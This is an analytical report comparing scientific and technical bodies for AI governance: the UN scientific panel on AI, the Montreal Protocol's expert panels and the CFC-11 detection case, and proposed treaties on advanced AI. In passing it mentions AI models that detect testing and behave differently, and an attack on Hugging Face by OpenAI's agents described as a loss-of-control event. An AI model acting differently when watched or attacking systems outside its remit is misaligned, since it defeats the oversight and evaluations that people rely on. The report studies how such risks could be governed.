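An expert committee under the Council of Europe's AI convention could look into such delays, because the EU will apply the convention largely through the AI Act. It could ask which member states have a working authority, how many inspectors each authority employs and how many complaints it has handled.

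## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to all 193 member states of the United Nations, but it has no treaty to apply. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise research on what AI can do and how it affects people. The panel cannot examine governments, as GREVIO does, or ask a regulator to demand documents from a company, as the EU's panel can. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

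### How the UN chose its experts

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one report a year, plus short briefs when the panel considers them necessary. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a policy's likely effects but should not tell governments to adopt it. Like the AI convention, the resolution does not cover military uses.

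The Secretary-General invited applications and recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. The Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet, reported that there were more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one.

Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's panel, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

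Candidates must disclose all their conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish this information, and it does not bar people who work for AI companies. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms. The EU's rules would exclude anyone employed by a provider of AI systems.

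### The vote on the appointments

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

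The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to regulate or stifle new technology. The panel cannot regulate anyone, so this objection fits it poorly. The Inquirer reports that the United States also complained that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI and that the UN had not chosen the panel's members transparently.

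Governments had little say over individual members because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could register these reservations only by abstaining on all 40 people.

The United Kingdom voted in favour and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements. The resolution leaves all of this to the panel. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague text.

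### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings. They drew on nearly 400 existing sources and did no experiments of their own. The report represents their "broad consensus", but no member has to agree with every point.

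The panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act now, they may rely on poor evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late.

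Some of the harms the panel describes are already widespread. People have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexual deepfakes. The panel also links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health crises, some fatal. It finds that many AI systems used in public decisions are too opaque for people to hold anyone legally accountable or obtain a remedy. The households whose benefits the welfare office wrongly stopped faced a similar problem.

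The evidence on jobs is mixed. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Denmark. It concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, and the panel does not say whether the Danish one covers the same age group, so some of the difference could come from the ages of the workers studied.

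*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) overlaps with the UN panel's work. It reviews the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than the panel's. Governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. The UN panel also has to consider AI's benefits and its effects on development, and it reports to every UN member.

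Agreement between the two reports does not amount to two independent confirmations, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

### What the panel could not establish

The panel lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Two of these are whether AI will make whole economies more productive and how it will affect employment. Forecasts of its effect on productivity and output range from a gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if machines take over all work. The panel is also unsure how much AI helps terrorists develop biological or chemical weapons, and how much AI and its supply chain harm people and the environment.

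The last two gaps matter most for monitoring. Researchers have recorded many effects on individuals, but they do not know how these combine to change public trust, political participation or social cohesion. They also have little evidence on whether AI rules work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to binding laws, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. An expert committee attached to a treaty could help by collecting figures on complaints and appeals from Parties and publishing them for the UN panel to use.

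Existing research is also concentrated in rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. The panel expects AI's economic and social effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data, but it cannot order either change.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised how little the panel had disclosed about its members and funding. The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amount or conditions of each donation, and it includes no declarations of members' interests.

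Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish members' full declarations of interest and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if those ties had no effect on the panel's findings, publishing them earlier would have let readers judge for themselves.

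Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreements, although the panel says recording them is part of its job. This is a serious weakness because a government deciding whether to delay a new system needs to know whether 38 members agreed on a risk or only 22.

They object that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models, yet relies on evidence from those companies. This objection is harder to act on because the panel has no power to obtain better evidence. The panel could, however, mark which findings depend on developers' figures and explain how far it trusts those figures.

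### The reception in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. The panel presents its report there, and the two countries chairing the meeting then write a summary. Governments do not vote on the panel's findings and need not reply to them.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

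Governments disagreed more about what deserved attention than about the panel's facts. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the 1,500 written submissions received before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. The final summary also called for more investment in developing countries' capacity and for protecting human rights and children.

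The EU's representative said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed. The United States, which had voted against the panel's members, sent a White House adviser who emphasised economic growth and wider use of AI. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion held later in July. Some participants credited the report with extending the UN's debate from capacity-building to safety and security, while others found the Geneva talks too abstract. Participants also noted that the panel's members serve until 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can extend both during a review in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If it let the Dialogue lapse, the panel could still brief the Assembly but would lose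 its main audience of ministers and outside groups.

### What it can do without a treaty

The panel can work quickly and speak publicly about events anywhere. On 21 September 2026 it published its first brief, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, warned that stopping this attack did not show that people could reliably control AI agents. The EU's panel held its special meeting on the subject almost three weeks later, but its members could then put questions to OpenAI through the AI Office. The UN panel could also write to OpenAI, but the company would not have to reply.

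Governments can also refuse to give the panel information. Suppose 30 countries use software to look for benefit fraud, and researchers have studied it in four of them. In all four, the software flagged immigrant households far more often than others. If the panel published this pattern, governments in the other 26 countries could no longer plausibly claim that nobody knew of the risk. But the panel could not make them release their own flag rates, or check a government's claim that its software was different. The resolution gives the panel no procedure for reviewing an individual state, visiting a ministry or hearing a complaint.

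The ban on prescribing policy is less strict than it sounds. The July report says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is close to a recommendation. A government that dislikes the statement might accuse the panel of exceeding its mandate, as employers accused the ILO's experts. The panel would be less open to that accusation if it reported which incentives have worked, assuming it had the evidence.

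### The Oxford alternative

Governments could have given themselves a larger role. While they were still negotiating, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a three-layer body. The paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

The top body would be a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. The council would approve the members of an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to governments or industry. Below the committee, four permanent working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to the technology, and sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties. The UN's panel combines these roles in 40 people and sets up working groups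 as needed.

The proposed council could also change the experts' wording in the annual report, but only by a two-thirds majority, or 27 of its 40 votes. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. If the experts wrote that fraud-detection software often treats immigrants unfairly, and 15 council members used such software, all 15 could add footnotes, but they would need 12 more votes to delete the sentence.

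However, the council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote. Fourteen votes against would block it, so the 15 governments could threaten to do this unless the experts softened the sentence. The working groups would at least have published their drafts by then, which would make the evidence hard to suppress.

Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they expect governments to take a report more seriously after approving it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works on a similar principle, with governments approving the summary line by line. Oweke notes that a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. During the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence.

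The final design protects the wording better than the Oxford proposal would have. It protects less well against company influence, because the Oxford plan would have kept people with current industry jobs off the main committee. The UN could adopt that rule for the next panel without giving governments a vote on the text.

### Should the science stay apart from compliance?

Keeping the scientific panel separate from treaty compliance gives governments less reason to fight over the facts. If a finding by the panel could put a welfare ministry in breach of a treaty, the ministry would have a strong motive to lobby over who joined the panel, withhold data from researchers and dispute every estimate. Scientists also need to be able to say that the evidence is uncertain, whereas a compliance committee eventually has to decide whether a state has met its obligations. A panel that isn't tied to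 a treaty can also study AI in China and the United States whether or not those countries accept any legal obligations.

The panel's short history only partly supports this argument. The panel began work within a year of its founding resolution and won 117 votes, while the AI convention still needs ratifications. But voting for a list of experts requires almost nothing of a government, and the United States did not support the panel despite its lack of power.

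Findings are also easy to ignore when governments have no duty to respond to them. Ukraine has to pass GREVIO's report to its parliament, and a government that the ILO's experts criticise may have to explain itself in front of its own unions. No government has to do anything with the UN panel's report. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at its launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). That could embarrass a minister later, but only if someone at home remembers the finding and asks about it. Ressa herself asked in an interview with UN News (2026) whether member states would act.

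The two tasks can be connected while staying in separate bodies, as under the ozone treaty, where expert panels advise governments that have binding duties. Without amending the AI convention, its Conference of the Parties could use the reporting form to ask every Party what it had done about a few of the UN panel's findings, such as the opacity of automated public decisions. It could choose new findings for each round of reports, and the panel would not have to judge any Party. A government that had done nothing could still say so, but it would have to do so in writing.

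## The ozone treaty's expert panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people, crops and sea life from ultraviolet radiation. Its 198 Parties must regularly review those limits with the help of expert panels, and they can tighten many of the limits without a new round of ratifications. There is no comparable process for turning the findings of the UN's AI panel into binding rules.

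The treaty has worked well. Its Parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, including nearly all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a summary from the UN's weather agency, WMO.

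### Three panels and a fixed timetable

Under Article 6, the Parties must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. Governments must therefore both commission expert reports and reconsider the treaty's controls in light of them.

The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines substitutes, costs and emissions. It has about 20 members and five specialist committees, and more than 150 volunteers do its work.

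The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out TEAP's rules. Governments nominate its members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. They may not be current government representatives or take instructions from anyone. People who work in the chemical or refrigeration industries can serve if they declare that work. Members may omit a commercial secret from their declarations, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. An AI panel that needed engineers from large companies could copy this rule. TEAP's reports must also reflect minority views, which critics found missing from the UN panel's first report.

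TEAP does not recommend policy or judge the merits of a country's plans. A separate Implementation Committee, made up of governments, examines possible breaches and recommends a response to the Meeting of the Parties. In November 2025 the Meeting suspended a Party's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder substitute for CFCs, with other Parties.

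The same meeting ran late into the night because governments could not agree on who should fill an Eastern European seat on the Implementation Committee. They did not settle the committee's membership until July 2026, at an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### How a finding becomes law

The Parties can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers through a procedure called adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The Parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote. The 1990 London Amendment requires that vote to include a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others.

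An adjustment binds every Party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments. No parliament has to ratify it, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty.

HCFC limits for developed countries depended partly on a percentage of the CFCs each had consumed in 1989. In *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, governments cited the Article 6 assessments and lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. They adopted the change in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all Parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

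Adding a new group of gases requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 the Parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. It entered into force in January 2019. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 Parties had ratified it, so 25 still had no duty to cut these gases. This process is still easier than amending the Council of Europe's AI convention, where every Party must accept an amendment.

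Governments remain free to reject the experts' advice. In May 2026 TEAP estimated that the fund for helping developing countries comply would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November the Parties settled on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. Several rich countries had argued that the estimate relied on unrealistic assumptions, which was a reasonable argument given the unspent money.

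### A gas that no country reported making

CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop making it for such uses by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam would keep leaking the gas, but less each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They used air samples from remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its partners.

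They calculated the emissions by balancing gains against losses. The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the middle of the decade. About one part in 57.5 breaks down each year, or roughly 94,000 tonnes. But the total was falling by only about 0.5 per cent a year, or 27,000 tonnes, so roughly 67,000 tonnes of new gas must have been entering the air each year.

Emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation might account for as much as half of the increase.

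Montzka's team had other evidence that the rest was real. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, and the simulations reproduced a growing gap only when emissions rose. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation because the leakage rate would have had to double in about 15 years, which left unreported new production as the remaining explanation.

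### Tracing it to eastern China

Hawaii was too far away to show which country was responsible. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to catch plumes of polluted air before they disperse. Weather models then showed where each plume had come from.

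Eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Nobody has located the rest, partly because many regions have no suitable stations nearby.

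The measurements also could not identify the factories or even the industry responsible. But the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes.

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The ministry's inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production in late 2018 and 2019, far too little to explain the emissions.

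But emissions did fall. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) calculated a drop of 18,000 tonnes in one year, give or take 6,000. Emissions in 2019 were 52,000 tonnes, give or take 10,000, which was about the level before the rise. According to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), eastern China's emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes. That fall accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global decline, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

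Montzka and his colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions. The timing is consistent with this, and the pandemic cannot explain the fall because emissions had dropped before 2020. They estimate that the illegal production also added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam, which will leak for many years.

### What the official reports would have shown

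A committee that relied on governments' reports would have found almost perfect compliance, since reported production was close to zero and no document contradicted it. The scientists could challenge that figure because they did not need China's permission to sample air in Hawaii, South Korea or Japan.

Independent measurement was useful again when China said it was dealing with the problem. Its inspections had found so little that outsiders had good reason to doubt they were working. The air samples showed that emissions had fallen, which also helped the Chinese government, since few people would have believed its claim without them.

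Detection was still slow. The extra emissions began around 2013, and the first study appeared in May 2018. The scientists had to watch the trend for several years to be sure it was not caused by unusual weather.

Measurement has been less successful with HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. The amount in the air implies emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and industry data can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The panels had found no new source to account for the gap, and some delegates questioned the value of asking them for another update. A year later, in Kigali, the Parties still asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

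More stations would help. In a statement from the University of Bristol (2021) after the CFC-11 episode, the atmospheric scientist Ray Weiss said that the Parties were expanding measurements in key regions. But in November 2026 the Parties still could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate new stations, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they adopted no decision.

### Could anyone measure AI from outside?

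CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor. Scientists can express the problem as one quantity, in tonnes, and they know how quickly it should decline if everyone complies. The gas also crosses borders and stays in the air for decades, so a factory cannot hide its emissions for long.

AI's effects have none of these advantages. Wrongful benefit suspensions, lost jobs and fake campaign videos cannot be measured in a common unit, and people disagree about whether some effects are harmful. A finance minister might count a caseworker's lost job as a saving. There is also no agreed forecast, like the one for CFC-11, to compare the results with.

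Public offices and their suppliers also hold most of the evidence. If a welfare ministry reported that its software treated immigrants fairly, scientists in a neighbouring country could not take a sample to check the claim.

Outsiders can test some systems on their own. A university could submit 1,000 pairs of invented CVs to a recruitment website, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. A consistent gap would be reasonably good evidence of discrimination, though it would not show how many real applicants lost an interview. For software inside a public office, the nearest equivalent of a measuring station would be a set of logs that independent researchers could read.

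### What an AI treaty could borrow

The adjustment procedure would be useful wherever an AI treaty contained numbers. Suppose an annex gives public offices 60 days to decide appeals against benefit suspensions, and an expert panel then finds that most households fall behind on their rent after 30 days without benefits. One Party proposes a 30-day limit, the secretariat circulates the proposal six months before the next meeting, and two-thirds of the Parties vote in favour. Six months after formal notice, public offices must meet the new deadline, even in countries that voted against it.

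The Council of Europe's convention has almost nothing to adjust in this way, because its duties are general. Parties would first have to agree on some numbers, perhaps in a protocol. Many governments would also hesitate to let other countries change their administrative law without a vote in their own parliaments. The ozone treaty eased a similar worry by allowing adjustments only to limits on listed gases. AI negotiators could restrict adjustments to a few items, such as appeal deadlines and how long offices must keep their logs.

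A fixed timetable would be easier to adopt and would prevent governments from postponing an awkward review indefinitely, but four years is a long time in AI. TEAP also reports on technical progress every year and can set up a temporary task force when the Parties have an urgent question, as it did on CFC-11. An AI treaty could combine annual reports with a compulsory review of its rules every two or three years.

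The Implementation Committee is a less suitable model. Diplomats have little room to be lenient towards a friendly country that has a limit of 30 tonnes and consumes 40. The duties in the AI convention are more general and leave far more room for leniency, so an AI treaty would need independent experts to assess compliance as well as to study the effects.

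## Technical bodies in proposed treaties on advanced AI

Several researchers have proposed treaties on the most advanced AI that would limit the number of computing operations a developer can use to train a model. Like the ozone treaty, these treaties would limit a measurable quantity. The most ambitious proposals would let technical staff enter data centres, stop training runs and change legal limits overnight. No existing AI instrument gives experts these powers.

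### The Coalition Technical Body

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most detailed of these draft treaties. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence could wipe out humanity if someone builds it before researchers know how to control it, and they would ban it for decades if necessary.

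An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the proposed treaty. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the daily work, including tracking chips, checking how they are used and policing research. The Council would set and fund the CTB's budget and appoint its head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once.

The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers could freely train models with fewer than 10^22 operations, but would need permission for runs between the two limits. To get it, they would first give the CTB the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The CTB could ask for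 copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

The CTB can enforce these limits only if it knows where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities it has declared to the CTB. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. It would therefore be hard to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

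The CTB could monitor the declared facilities with inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so the CTB could also require connections slow enough to make large-scale training impractical. If the CTB still could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

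*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the strictest audits, which aim to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Research would be harder to police than chips. The draft bans research that would make training much more efficient, and the CTB would decide which projects fall under the ban. Cameras cannot detect ideas, so it would rely on whistleblowers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the limits on computing would not last without such restrictions. The computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate,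 a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^23 in two years.

### Emergency changes and the veto

Because of this trend, the CTB must be able to change its limits quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. To last beyond thirty days, the change would need the Council's approval, which either the United States or China could block. Each country also has a general veto over the CTB's decisions, so either could apparently end the change sooner.

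Suppose researchers find a way to train models with a third of the usual computation. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to 3 × 10^23. The United States refuses to approve the change, and on 31 March the old limit returns. An American company with 1,000 H100s could then complete a run of almost 10^24 operations in about twelve days, but it would need written approval from the Chinese inspectors, who could refuse. Each country could therefore stop the other's large training runs but could not make it accept a lower limit.

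Other countries would have much less control. A French company would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, while France would have no veto unless it joined the Council. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is slower, but it gives no single country a veto.

The CTB would be an expert body but not an independent one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, describes such a body as staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. The draft relies on rivalry rather than neutrality, since Chinese and American inspectors would each have good reason to report the other country's violations. This would work less well if both governments wanted to ignore the same violation. The Council can recall the Director-General, but apparently only if both governments agree, so she could keep her post after a dispute with one of them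 but not with both.

The CTB would not track AI's effects on society either. The welfare office's fraud software almost certainly took far fewer than 10^22 operations to train, so the CTB would not examine it even if it wrongly cut off many households.

### Safety institutes and a new agency

Other proposals give more of the work to national bodies. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that they suggested training limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. They recommend a conditional treaty, under which a company could train a model above the limit as long as government testers were satisfied that the risk was acceptable.

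The testers would come from AI safety institutes such as the United Kingdom's, which are public bodies that examine advanced models. The institutes would set the limit, test models during training and decide whether the risk was too high. If it was, governments would have to make the company pause. An international body might also inspect facilities to reduce suspicion between states.

The proposal would give technical staff real influence over governments, but for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models that companies develop in its own country. Others would then have to trust, for example, an American institute's verdict on an American model, and the proposal has no rule for settling disagreements between institutes. The tests are also immature, and the British institute has said that they cannot be used to certify a system as safe.

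*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would begin by testing advanced models, then monitor whether countries' own rules met common standards, and later try out inspections of data centres. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

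Of all these bodies, Belfield's agency would come closest to reviewing governments. It would also give them a material reason to cooperate, which the Council of Europe's AI convention does not. But the few countries that control the chip supply would have to refuse sales to any other country that failed the review, including their allies. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take decades.

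### A framework first, with the machinery in later protocols

Governments could first agree on a convention that sets broad duties and creates a Conference of the Parties, then add precise obligations and ways of enforcing them in later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines this framework-and-protocol model for AI. Under it, countries that disagree about inspections can still join the convention and keep negotiating.

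Under a framework convention, the institutions left to later protocols may be set up very late or not at all. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN's climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The ozone treaties were much faster, with the Montreal Protocol taking effect within four months of its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

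Villalobos and Maas therefore prefer a hybrid. Where states already agree, for instance that some uses of AI are unacceptable, the convention should contain specific duties and a body that can check compliance immediately. It should also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. If full verification proves too controversial, the convention could start with a basic system that the Conference of the Parties can strengthen without a new protocol.

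The last idea would suit an expert committee, which could begin work without powers of inspection. Deadlines are less dependable, because they require parties to negotiate a protocol but not to agree on one. Villalobos and Maas do not treat the Council of Europe's convention as a model, because it focuses too little on the most advanced AI and exempts too much.

### Who decides when the limits end

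A treaty that has experts help to impose limits on AI could also let them decide when to lift those limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. Their rules on ending obligations mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

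A treaty could let a council of AI safety experts decide when development has become safe enough. Finke expects governments to resist this. A government might worry more about unemployment than the experts did, or be willing to accept more risk, and would then see their verdict as a limit on its sovereignty. Governments might more readily accept a council that only judged whether researchers had solved an agreed list of technical problems.

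Finke's own recommendation leaves the final decision to governments. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a very large data centre has taken.

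A treaty with temporary limits is easier for a cautious government to sign than a ban of unknown length. But if the parties failed to agree on an extension, the limits would apparently lapse, so a government that wanted to resume development might only have to refuse to extend them. Scher and colleagues intend their limits to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

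### A body that only publishes

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body that would question AI companies, their investors, and the businesses and ministries that use their systems, but would not carry out inspections. It would first ask who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it run. It would then ask who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what they can do if they disagree. Its third question would be what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it.

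A good answer must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop can still pass if it admits this. The body would show each organisation its judgment before publication, then publish the answer, the judgment, the reasons and the organisation's unedited reply together. It would issue its first judgments within eight weeks of the deadline for answers and update them every six months.

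The body would have five to seven members, from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law, and no company or fund under review could have a seat. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This would give them much more protection than the CTB's Director-General has. The proposal does not specify who would appoint them.

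Participating AI companies and investors would pay into a common pool. None could provide more than 20 per cent, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would also have to secure two years of funding before publishing a judgment. Under its sunset clause, it would close after two years if no AI company or investment fund had taken part, in which case it would probably never have had the money to judge anyone. A single participant would keep it open, whether or not its work had changed anything.

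Suppose the welfare ministry replies that its director of benefits has had the power to switch off the fraud software since 1 March, that caseworkers challenged 400 of last year's 10,000 flags, and that nobody has tested the off switch. This reply would meet the standard for the question about internal control, although the software wrongly cut off 9,000 households, because the body would judge only whether someone was in charge. It would leave others to judge how well she was doing her job. A journalist who read the reply might well ask why caseworkers had challenged so few flags.

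### Inspection or publicity?

Supporters of inspection argue that a developer hiding something will not disclose it in a questionnaire. If a single secret project could cause a catastrophe, catching most violations is not enough. Publicity also does little to reduce competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves report that the heads of leading AI companies said in September 2026 that none of them could slow down alone. A treaty could bind all of them, whereas a company can publish an excellent answer without slowing down.

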